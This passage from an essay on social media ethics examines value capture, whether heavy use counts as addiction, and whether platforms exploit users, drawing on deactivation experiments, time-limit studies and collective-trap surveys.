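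White thinks the harm is to people's values, and draws on two ideas from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when someone replaces a rich and subtle value with a simple measure. A person buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about their step count, or joins Twitter to make friends and ends up counting followers. Value capture can lead to value collapse, in which people stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. Someone who cares only about steps may ignore the bad sleep that would have made them reconsider that focus.

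Suppose Omar took up lifting to feel well, but now films himself and chooses exercises by how many likes they get. He endorses this wholeheartedly, partly because he no longer notices anything that counts against it. His case is a problem for accounts that rely on endorsement. Dworkin's later account explains better what has gone wrong, because it focuses on the ability to question one's desires, and Omar has become less able to do this.

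White's evidence for this process is limited. In one experiment, participants learned to associate a colour with money, and the colour later slowed them in a task where it was irrelevant. This shows that rewards influence attention, but White concedes that a reward is not quite the same as a value, and that laboratory conditions differ from life online. The result also partly supports the control argument, because the colour distracted people who were trying to find something else.

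Even if White is right, ranking may not be the main cause of Omar's obsession with likes. He could become just as obsessed on a chronological feed, so the argument applies more directly to displaying like counts than to predicting engagement.

### Friends, schools and newspapers

If Omar's brother had dragged him to the gym, few people would doubt that his love of lifting was his own. Parents choose their children's first books, schools decide which subjects pupils study, and newspapers influence what their readers worry about. If an outside cause were enough to make a desire not a person's own, nobody would have any desires of their own. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that autonomy cannot require freedom from every outside influence.

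Newspapers also seek profit, and Omar's brother probably knows him better than any recommender system does, so neither the profit motive nor personal knowledge sets feeds apart. Schuster and Lazar reply that feeds combine personal knowledge with reach. Friends know a few people well and billboards reach thousands of strangers, while a feed adapts to each of its millions of users. This gives the company great power over what a whole population cares about, but it does not show that Omar's desire is any less his own than if he had picked it up from his brother.

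It matters more to Omar that he can question his brother. He can ask why they are going to the gym, suspect that his brother just wants company, and refuse. A good brother would also stop if he saw the gym was making Omar miserable. The feed responds to Omar's misery only if that misery changes what he does, and it cannot give him a reason for introducing him to lifting.

A newspaper's readers all see the same front page, so other people can criticise it and Omar can read their criticism. Parents can likewise find out what a school teaches. Hardly anyone but Omar sees his feed, so nobody is likely to point out that cooking has disappeared from it. His brother, his doctor and his newspaper may also influence him in conflicting ways, whereas a feed can keep showing him a subject once he has watched it. These are differences of degree, and a company could reduce them by explaining its recommendations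 and offering more variety. But they make it harder for Omar to examine how he came by his desire, which Christman's account requires him to be able to do.

Omar might look at the whole history and still be a happy lifter, but that would not entirely clear the company. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish being autonomous from having one's right to autonomy respected, and a company can violate that right without changing anyone, for example by designing a misleading advert that experienced users see through. Omar could therefore consistently say that his love of lifting is his own and that the company should not have cultivated it without caring whether he would want it to.

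## Is heavy social media use an addiction?

Few people would call Omar an addict, however many lifting videos he watches, because he can put his phone down whenever he likes. Nora decides every night to stop watching and then plays another video. People who say they are addicted to an app often mean something like this, but a clinician would want to know more about Nora before calling her addicted.

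### Habit, compulsive use and clinical addiction

A habit is something a person has done so often that a familiar situation prompts them to do it with little thought. Someone who opens Instagram every time they sit down on the bus has a habit, and may be happy with it. Use is compulsive if the person repeatedly fails to limit it despite wanting to, as Nora does.

Clinical addiction usually involves more than this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón names three signs: tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, and harm to other parts of the person's life. If Nora felt fine during a week without her phone, and her work had not suffered, her use would be compulsive but probably not an addiction.

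An addiction does not have to involve a drug. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use, recognises gambling disorder as an addiction. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, also recognises gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over gaming, puts it before other activities and continues despite the harm. The problem must seriously impair the person's life and will normally have lasted at least a year. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more study.

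Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises social media addiction (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026, *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*). Some people may still be addicted. American psychiatrists did not class gambling disorder as an addiction until 2013, though people had trouble with gambling long before then. But without an agreed diagnosis, nobody can say with confidence how many people are addicted to social media.

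The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people whose use seriously damages their lives and who still cannot stop, but she does not think it fits the vast majority of users. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her at length and agrees.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have no diagnosis to rely on, so they use questionnaires. The best known is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which asks about six signs of addiction: thinking about social media a lot, using it to change one's mood, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse after trying to cut down. People answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5, so totals range from 6 to 30. *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*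 used an Instagram version and counted a score of 24 or more as addictive behaviour.

People with very different symptoms can get the same score. Someone who answers 4 to every question scores 24. So does someone who answers 5 to four questions but only 2 to those about withdrawal and conflict, which are two of the signs that matter most to clinicians.

The number of people who appear addicted also depends heavily on the threshold researchers use. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked American adults how often they experienced 16 possible signs of phone addiction. About 84% often or always had at least one of the milder signs, such as using the phone for longer than they intended, and 41% had at least one of the more severe signs, such as trying and failing to cut down. On average, though, each severe sign affected only 11% of people.

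Gunschera and colleagues warn that adapting questions about drug use to social media can make normal behaviour look like an illness. For example, someone who has just started a relationship may think about their messages all day and feel restless without their phone, but that doesn't mean they need treatment.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists define addiction by patterns of use rather than symptoms, as a combination of habit formation, in which using something now increases demand for it later, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Either can occur alone: someone who practises the piano every day may form a habit without any failure of self-control, and someone may eat more cake at a wedding than they had planned without forming a habit.

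Allcott and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the two separately. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through adverts on Facebook and Instagram that did not mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app, Phone Dashboard, which recorded what they had open on their Android phones. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The 1,933 people in the final analysis had been averaging 153 minutes a day on these apps.

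The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants money to cut their use for three weeks, equivalent to $2.50 for each hour they gave up, to a maximum of $150. Participants learned about the offer three weeks before it began. The table shows how much less they used the apps than people without the offer.

| Period | Reduction in minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments began | 5 |
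| Three weeks of payments | 56 |
| First three weeks after the payments | 19 |
| Next three weeks | 12 |

The reduction in use faded gradually after the payments stopped, which suggests that using the apps less had weakened people's desire for them. If the apps were not habit-forming, use should have returned to normal immediately. There are other possible explanations, some of which Allcott and colleagues mention. People may have learned that they didn't miss the apps much, or let some online friendships lapse.

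Participants correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect. Yet they hardly cut down on their use in the three weeks before the payments began, even though this would have made it easier to earn the money later. They seemed to know that the apps were habit-forming but to ignore this when deciding whether to use them.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, so people were deciding in advance how much to use an app. Setting limits was optional, and participants got no reward for doing it. Someone who always used an app for as long as they had planned would have little reason to set a limit.

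Even so, 89% set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks of the study. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks.

This is good evidence that many people want help using these apps less. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the tool would probably reduce use less if people had to find it themselves in a settings menu. Participants also spent an extra 12 minutes a day on other phone apps, roughly half the time they had saved.

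Participants without the tool or the payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep using an app that makes them worse off only if they fail to foresee their own lapses. Most participants seem to have foreseen theirs fairly well, but the surveys had just reminded them how much they had been using the apps, and some may have been badly wrong even though the average error was small.

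### Where the figure of 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of the app use they studied. By this estimate, people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they always stuck to what they would have chosen in advance. It does not mean that 31% of users are addicts.

The calculation starts with temptation, which the model treats as an extra benefit that people count when an app is in front of them but not when they plan ahead. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. The limits reduced it by about 24 minutes in their first three weeks, so resisting temptation had the same effect as a smaller payment:

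$2.50 × 24 / 56 ≈ $1.10 an hour

In other words, charging people about $1.10 an hour would bring their use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

Habit then makes the effect of temptation larger. On the researchers' estimates, each extra minute a day that someone keeps up adds about 0.49 minutes to their later daily use. Those 0.49 minutes strengthen the habit further, and so on:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + ...) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

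About half of the 48 minutes therefore comes from the model rather than directly from the experiment. The model also predicts that the effect of the limits would grow as people's habits weakened, but the effect shrank slightly, so the habit part of the calculation may be too large. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although many users could extend them. If some temptation remained, the true figure would be higher. Most of the other assumptions they tried also gave higher figures.

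Participants varied widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also stress that something people overuse can still have value. They put the cost of overuse to Americans at about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

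The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were spending more time on their phones, and before short videos became so common. Participants reported similar problems when asked about 2019, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the result. It is harder to know what the same experiment would find on TikTok today.

### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

If people use social media more than is good for them, they might feel better without it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to leave Facebook for four weeks. The researchers then took the 61% who would do it for less than $102 and paid a randomly chosen group of them $102 to deactivate their accounts.

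In one experiment, people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of therapies such as self-help and group training. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than participants who had stayed on Facebook, which is consistent with Facebook being habit-forming.

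About 80% of those who left Facebook said leaving had been good for them. But the typical user wanted about $100 to stay away for four weeks, and four weeks without it lowered the amount people asked for by at most 14%. People may value things about Facebook that don't make them happier. Those who left knew less about the news, for example.

A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to leave the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to leave for one week. They then asked how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

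The longer break from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Psychological treatments improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so the Facebook effect was 22% as large and the Instagram effect 15%. On average, the improvements were equivalent to about four people in a hundred feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

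These effects are small, but the experiments did not test giving up feeds altogether. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it on them. Some presumably exchanged one engagement-optimised feed for another. The people who find it hardest to stop may also have been less likely to take part. The 2018 experiment left out everyone who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook, and fewer than 1% of those invited to the 2020 experiment completed it.

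Feeling better without something also does not show that a person was addicted to it. A dull job can make someone unhappy without being addictive, and regular coffee drinkers may get headaches when they stop, even if coffee does them no harm. The deactivation experiments measure harm, so the experiment with payments and limits is better evidence of addiction in the economists' sense.

Much of the public argument is about teenagers, whom none of these experiments included. People who blame social media for teenagers' poor mental health can point to a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which found that college students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their campuses in 2004 and 2005. In the 2020 experiment, women aged 18 to 24 gained more than any other group from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations), although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Sceptics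 reply that most of the research is correlational, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online. Allcott and colleagues found that correlational methods gave misleading answers on their own data. Techdirt reads Nesi and the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina as saying that social media is not inherently harmful to children but causes real problems for a small group. Both sides could be partly right if most of the harm falls on a few teenagers.

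### People who feel addicted

In 2025 the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood published two studies about Instagram users who think they are addicted. The first surveyed 380 American adults. About 18% believed they were addicted, but only 2% had the symptoms of addiction, according to Science Media Centre Spain.

In the second study, half of the 824 participants thought about their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about how they used it, while the rest answered straight away. Those who had thought about addiction felt guiltier and less in control. Anderson and Wood conclude that most heavy users have a habit, and that calling it an addiction may make it harder to change. But the study only measured how people felt just after thinking about addiction, not whether they went on to use Instagram more.

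The 16% of participants who account for the gap between 18% and 2% may still have real problems. When they say they are addicted, they may only mean that they keep using Instagram for longer than they intend, which the experiment with time limits suggests is common. The participants had an average age of 44, and Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* reports that they needed to use Instagram only once a month to take part. The figures could be quite different for 20-year-olds who use it every day. Even 2% would be two million people on a platform with a hundred million users.

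Rincón agrees that people should not confuse habits with addictions, but says that she and her colleagues see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Patients usually come to them about another problem, such as anxiety or depression, and the problem with social media emerges later.

### Looking for signs of addiction in TikTok users

In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that excessive social media use can affect the brain in ways similar to substance abuse. Gunschera and colleagues tested whether TikTok users behave as two leading theories of addiction predict, though they did not use brain scans.

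According to one theory, addiction makes people want a drug more without making them like it more, so they work harder and harder for something they may no longer enjoy. According to the other, people with an addiction carry on out of habit even when the reward gets worse. Gunschera and colleagues measured wanting by letting people choose whether to make an effort to earn time on an app. They then estimated each person's general willingness to make that effort, whatever the size of the reward.

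In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 could earn time on TikTok in one session and Netflix in another. They were about equally willing to work for both, but enjoyed TikTok less. The gap between wanting and liking TikTok came from weak liking, not from the strong wanting that the theory predicts.

The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed with the statement "I feel addicted to TikTok" with 113 who disagreed. Both groups could earn ordinary TikTok or a version with no colour or sound. The people who felt addicted were not clearly more willing to work for TikTok than the others, but they liked it more. Scores on the Bergen scale were also unrelated to how much people wanted TikTok.

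Everyone enjoyed the grey, silent version much less, but on average their general willingness to work for it did not fall, which could be a sign of habit. This pattern was no stronger among people who felt addicted, who if anything adjusted more to the worse version, so it does not explain why they felt addicted.

These results are a good reason not to say that TikTok works like a drug, but they do not rule out every resemblance to addiction. The evidence that people wanted TikTok and Netflix equally was weak, and Netflix, which plays the next episode automatically, may itself encourage some compulsive viewing. The researchers did not test whether reminders of TikTok triggered cravings, or how well people could control their impulses. They accept that people who feel unable to stop have a real problem, but doubt that treatments designed for drug addiction will help them.

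### Compulsion and choice

Some philosophers also object that much of the writing on the ethics of the attention economy treats addiction as a brain disease that replaces choice with compulsion. They argue that the two can coexist, because people can have some control over what they do and still find it very hard to do otherwise. Even a habit that now seems automatic, on this view, may have begun with choices people had reasons for.

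The payment experiment supports this view. People offered $2.50 an hour to cut back reduced their use by 39%, so most could use the apps much less when they had a good enough reason. But smokers also cut down when cigarettes become more expensive. The result therefore counts against the idea that addicts have no choice, but social media could still be addictive.

These critics also object to treating self-control as a store of willpower that runs down with use. On that account, Nora keeps watching at midnight because she used up her willpower during the day. The critics think she is instead weighing her options as they appear to her at the time, and at midnight the next video appeals to her more than being well rested tomorrow. If they are right, saving her willpower for the evening would not help much, but setting a limit at lunchtime might, because the video would tempt her less then. The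 limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment worked this way. This does not mean Nora is to blame for staying up, since the company also influences which options she has and how tempting they are.

### Which features make use compulsive?

Critics usually blame particular features, especially infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised ranking. Evidence that people use social media compulsively does not show which of these features, if any, is responsible.

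Participants set the tightest time limits on Facebook, but web browsers came second, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. Some people may have been using their browser to visit Facebook, but the result suggests that people can have trouble limiting their use of something that has no infinite scroll or recommender system of its own.

A feature can also increase use without making it compulsive. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish merely engaging features from addictive ones, which people would choose in advance not to have, even though they use them when they are there. Suppose autoplay adds twenty minutes to both Nora's and Omar's evening viewing. Although the increase is the same, autoplay is addictive for Nora if she would pay to have it switched off next week, and engaging for Omar if he would pay to keep it.

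To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how long they wanted to spend, and then ask whether they wanted to keep the feature after trying it.

The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram provide good evidence that personalised ranking increases engagement. They did not test whether people would have chosen in advance to have a feed without such ranking.

The time limits are indirect evidence that people miss the stopping points that infinite scroll and autoplay remove, since most people chose to set a limit when they could. But a limit that closes an app for the day is a much stronger measure than the end of a page or a pause between videos.

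The same experiment may provide a more precise test. When people reached their limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. If a two-minute wait works nearly as well as a complete block, the temptation must pass quickly, and a short break in a feed might be enough to help people stop. Allcott and colleagues are analysing these differences with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer.

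Notifications and likes arrive unpredictably, and critics often compare them to slot machine payouts. Gunschera and colleagues mention this idea, but their comparison of TikTok with Netflix cannot test it because the two apps differ in many other ways.

**Colour and sound.** People who want to use their phones less are often advised to switch them to greyscale, and Science Media Centre Spain repeats this advice in discussing Anderson and Wood's work. In Gunschera and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed TikTok much less without colour and sound but were generally no less willing to work for it. This gives some reason to doubt that greyscale does much on its own, but the experiment lasted only one session, and people might lose interest over several weeks.

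The platforms are in the best position to settle these questions. They constantly run A/B tests, which give different groups of users different versions of a feature, and they could ask the same users how long they had meant to stay. Allcott and colleagues want independent researchers to have access to the platforms' data, through partnerships with the companies or a legal requirement.

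## Does a company wrong users who cannot stop scrolling?

Nora may not be clinically addicted, but she could still have a complaint against the company whose app keeps her up at night. The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez argue that social media companies wrong people by designing platforms that addict them, whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

### Harm, insult and exploitation

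Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Addiction to social media seriously harms people.
2. The benefits of social media do not justify this harm, because companies could provide them without the addictive features.
3. Users' own activity supplies the data that make the product more addictive to them, which is demeaning.
4. Companies profit from their users' vulnerability in a way that disrespects them, which is wrongful exploitation.

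Bhargava and Velasquez explain why the harm matters morally by using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life with dignity requires. They cite studies linking addiction with damage to seven of these, including bodily health, friendship and the ability to plan one's life. Much of the damage comes from spending time on the app instead of sleeping, working or seeing friends.

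They admit that many of the studies are correlational, but point to experiments in which people who gave up social media became less depressed. That evidence now looks weaker. The large deactivation experiments found only small average improvements. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, covers four studies that failed to reproduce the benefits of an intervention to reduce screen time.

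The second premise answers the objection that social media does more good than harm. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that it may, but a surgeon who saves a patient's life still cannot justify an extra, useless cut. Likewise, people could message their friends without streaks or infinite scroll. The premise is harder to defend for personalised ranking, because the same predictions that keep Nora awake also lead Omar to videos he is glad to have seen.

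The insult comes from the way the feed learns. Each night the company uses Nora's viewing to predict what will keep her watching the next night, so it uses her against herself. Bhargava and Velasquez compare this with paternalism. A government that bans something for people's own good insults them by implying that they don't know what is best for them, but it at least cares what is best for them. In their view, a company that uses people's data to hook them treats their interests as if they didn't count.

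Bhargava and Velasquez take their account of exploitation from Allen Wood, who holds that exploiting people means using their weaknesses for one's own ends. This is not always wrong, since a basketball player may exploit a defender's lapse in attention. It becomes wrong when it is disrespectful, and Bhargava and Velasquez think the insult makes the exploitation of users disrespectful.

### The comparison with cigarettes and alcohol

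Tobacco companies also profit from addiction. Bhargava and Velasquez think social media differs because a feed adapts to each user's behaviour, while a cigarette is the same for every smoker and does not change as a person smokes more.

A recovering gambler can also stay away from casinos, but someone trying to quit social media probably still needs a phone or computer for work, and may feel the old craving every time they use it. Bhargava and Velasquez consider this a second vulnerability, which remains even after a person has overcome the addiction.

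They also see a difference in how the companies make money. A platform that sells advertising needs people to keep looking. A tobacco company, by contrast, earns just as much if its customer buys a packet and throws it away, and a streaming service with monthly subscriptions earns nothing extra when a subscriber watches all night.

This last contrast is weaker than it sounds, because people who throw their cigarettes away soon stop buying them. Online casinos can also adapt to their customers. The differences may explain why addictive feeds involve an additional insult, but they do not make feeds worse than cigarettes overall, since smoking kills a large share of those who keep smoking.

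### If most heavy users are not addicted

Bhargava and Velasquez wrote about addiction, but most heavy users are probably not clinically addicted. Their argument changes if "compulsive use" replaces "addiction" throughout.

The harm premise weakens most when the argument is applied to milder compulsive use. Studies that link addiction to suicidal thoughts or isolation provide little evidence of harm to someone who regularly watches for forty minutes longer than planned, and calling those forty minutes a human rights violation would be an exaggeration. But compulsive use by definition interferes with people's control over their time. Even a small harm needs a justification, so the second premise still counts against a feature that users would rather not have.

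The company demeans Nora, whether or not a psychiatrist would call her addicted, by using what it learns from her behaviour without caring whether this is good for her. Learning from her behaviour is not demeaning in itself, since the feed learns from Omar in the same way and he has little reason to feel insulted. A company that asked users how long they wanted to stay, and changed the feed accordingly, would avoid much of this criticism.

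The evidence for the third premise is also incomplete. Experiments show that personalised ranking raises engagement, but they do not show that a feed becomes harder to stop using the longer a person has used it.

The exploitation premise still mostly holds, because a company can profit from users' repeated failure to stop. The claim that cravings return years later comes from addiction research and may not apply to people who only have a bad habit.

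### Can someone who benefits be exploited?

Bhargava and Velasquez describe the case they discuss as the easier kind of exploitation, in which the exploited person ends up worse off. Many users seem to gain from social media overall, and it is harder to say whether anyone can exploit them.

Philosophers often define exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which does not require making them worse off. Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded in a blizzard and charges $2,000 for a job that normally costs $150. The motorist gladly pays, because freezing would be worse. Both gain, yet most people would say the driver has taken unfair advantage.

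A feed can do something similar. In the earlier illustration of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making the feed more moreish kept a user for nine items instead of five and cut their gain from 5 to 1. The user was still better off than without the app, but the company sold adverts beside four more items at the user's expense.

Choosing to deal with someone brings a duty to deal with them fairly, even if there was no duty to deal with them at all. A defender of the company could reply that it had no duty to build an app, so it seems odd to object to an offer that leaves people better off. But the tow-truck driver could say the same if he had been free to drive past.

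We can judge whether the price of a tow is fair by comparing it with the normal price. For a feed, a reasonable standard is how long the person would have chosen to spend if they had decided in advance. By this standard, only time beyond that is unfair, so a company that adds twenty minutes to Omar's evening with his approval does not exploit him.

A bakery also profits from weak resolve when the smell of its bread tempts people on a diet. Few would call this exploitation, partly because the bakery does not find out who is dieting and when they are hungriest. Nora's feed is much closer to a bakery that does find this out.

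### What users consent to

The obvious defence is that Nora consented, since she installed the app and nobody makes her open it. Consent usually counts if people know roughly what they are agreeing to, are capable of deciding and have a reasonable alternative.

The predictions people made in Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggest that most users know roughly how much time they will spend, so ignorance of the time involved does not usually undermine their consent.

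But at lunchtime Nora decides she wants to stop at eleven, and at midnight she taps the next video. If the company treats that tap as consent, it ignores her earlier decision. It could respect both decisions better by letting her set a limit at lunchtime that she could not remove at midnight. If it makes such limits hard to find or easy to dismiss, it has a weak case for calling the tap consent.

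Consent to stay also means less when leaving is difficult. Bhargava and Velasquez describe what it took to deactivate a Facebook account around 2020. The user had to find the right item in a menu of thirteen, choose again from a menu of five, look at photographs of friends who would "miss" them, give a reason for leaving and confirm more than once. Logging in again reversed the deactivation. Permanent deletion began only after thirty days, and one login during that time cancelled it.

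A person can validly consent to a deal and still be exploited by it. The stranded motorist understands the price and agrees to it, so the driver has not robbed him, but his consent does not make the price fair. Similarly, Nora's consent is a good answer to the charge that the company forces her to watch, but it does little to answer the charge that the company profits unfairly from her weakness.

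### The collective trap

Whether people have a reasonable alternative to an app depends partly on what other people use. A student who quits Instagram on their own may miss invitations, but if the whole campus quit, people would presumably send them some other way.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tried to measure this difference. In summer 2023 they surveyed American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the main analysis. They first asked how much they would have to pay each user to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. Students knew that a computer would draw an amount at random, and that anyone selected for the study would receive that amount if it exceeded their asking price. This gave them a reason to be honest, because someone who would leave for $40 but asked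 for $80 would get nothing if the computer drew $60.

The researchers then asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave if all other participating students at their university had also been asked to leave for payment. Finally, students chose between keeping things as they were and having all participating students, including themselves, deactivate.

| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
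|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave the platform. Among students who did not use the platform, the shares were 83% for TikTok and 56% for Instagram, though the group of Instagram non-users was much smaller.

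These averages show how a person can rationally stay on an app they wish did not exist. Suppose a campus without TikTok has a value of zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, or −$79. Being one of the few people still on TikTok is worth roughly $39, the figure in the second row.

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
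|---|---|---|
| The student stays | −$24 | $39 |
| The student leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The student is better off staying, whatever the others do. But when everyone stays, they all end up with −$24, although they could have had $0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if nobody is confused or weak-willed. A pact to leave would be fragile, because each student would be tempted to come back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people may enjoy being among the few with access.

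*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton of how such a network could grow. In the model, a few "instigators" join early because they gain status by doing so. "Resistors", who dislike the platform, join once staying away would leave them worse off. The researchers compare it to a party that people attend only because everyone else is going.

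The trap is a different problem from Nora's. Among Instagram users who would rather live in a world without the platform, 76% said they stayed for fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. Among the equivalent TikTok users, the figures were 40% and 33%. A student could be in the trap even if they spent exactly as long on Instagram each day as they had planned.

### How strong is the evidence for the trap?

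The evidence that most users want these platforms gone is mixed. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked, 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram, but only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok. Many of the TikTok users who would pay for a shared four-week break apparently don't want to abolish the platform. The Instagram average also obscures a split among users, since the median user would have wanted to be paid about $10 to accept a campus-wide break.

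The sample may also exaggerate the discontent. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Those who refused probably value the platforms more, though 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

The mass deactivation never took place, so nobody knows whether students would have enjoyed the break as much as they expected. It would have gone ahead at a university only if the researchers had recruited more than two-thirds of its students, which they did not manage anywhere. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance at 45% on average, so they did not treat the question as purely hypothetical, but the researchers concede that their instructions came close to deception.

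The wording of the questions does not seem to explain the result. When the researchers asked other students about navigation apps such as Google Maps, the average student wanted to be paid in return for everyone giving up the apps.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 2023 figures without a new experiment, so the direct evidence still seems to come from one team's surveys. Some members of that team have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media. Bursztyn and colleagues also warn that college students may differ from both children and older adults.

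People sometimes move between networks more easily than the idea of a trap suggests. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) tracked 276,431 academics on Twitter and Bluesky, and found that being able to use both made joining Bluesky an easy decision to make individually. But these academics were not abandoning Twitter. Their behaviour shows that it is easy to join a second network, which is little help to someone who wants to stop using social networks altogether.

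If the trap is real, it weakens the defence that users gain overall. A user who demands $55 to leave TikTok may still be $24 worse off because TikTok exists, so the $55 may not measure what the user gains from it.

That alone does not make the company guilty, since the pressure comes from other users. People without telephones also missed out once their friends had them. The company is more responsible when it makes non-users miss out on more than they have to. Bursztyn and colleagues give the examples of TikTok hiding comments and X blocking full threads for people without accounts. According to Donaldson, Instagram tested hiding like counts between 2019 and 2021. Users felt less lonely, but Instagram made hiding the counts optional and showed them by default.

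### Do users owe it to themselves to stop?

Nora might also be failing in a duty of her own. Aylsworth and Castro, in *Is There a Duty to Be a Digital Minimalist?*, begin with the comedian Esther Povitsky, who says she opens a book and then "I black out and I'm on Instagram". This looks like mere imprudence, but they think it may be a moral failure. Their argument follows Immanuel Kant:

1. Rational agency, the capacity to set and pursue ends, has dignity. Its value does not depend on anyone's desires, and nothing can replace it.
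2. People must respect whatever has dignity as an end, and never treat it merely as a means. This applies to their own rational agency as well as other people's.
3. They therefore have a duty to cultivate and protect their rational agency.
4. Compulsive use of phones threatens it, so they ought to aim to use their devices in ways that do not conflict with their ends.

Aylsworth and Castro call this aim digital minimalism, a term they take from the writer Cal Newport, though their version is less strict. It allows an app that keeps reminding its user to exercise, if she has decided to exercise. The duty is "imperfect" in Kant's sense: people must adopt the aim but have some freedom over how and how far they pursue it. Nora could make a good start by setting a limit at lunchtime.

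The fourth premise needs the most support. Aylsworth and Castro claim that phones weaken the brain's capacity for self-control, but their evidence is weak. They rely on Nir Eyal, who wrote a guide to designing habit-forming products. The argument doesn't need this claim about the brain, though, because someone who keeps abandoning her book for Instagram is already failing to pursue her ends.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have duties to themselves. If Omar owes his brother $50, his brother can cancel the debt. If Nora owes herself an early night, it seems she could cancel that too, and a duty she can cancel whenever she likes hardly binds her. Aylsworth and Castro reply that Nora cannot waive the duty, because it comes from the worth of rational agency.

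A more practical objection is that this argument shifts responsibility from designers to users. On this argument, Nora has a moral failing, even though a company spent years learning how to keep her watching. Aylsworth and Castro invite this objection by comparing their argument with Carol Hay's claim that oppressed people have a duty to resist their oppression. They have since acknowledged that it is troubling to treat the problem as entirely a matter of personal responsibility.

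Aylsworth and Castro also extend the theory in *On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (2022), where they argue for a matching duty to promote digital minimalism in other people. A designer who removes a stopping point because too many people stopped scrolling there would presumably violate that duty. Their *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others II* (2024) considers which duties of this kind the law may enforce.

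Nora's duty and the company's are compatible. The Kantian argument may give Nora a reason to set a limit, but it does not excuse the company for making her need one, just as an unlocked door does not excuse a burglar even though people ought to lock their doors.

### Children

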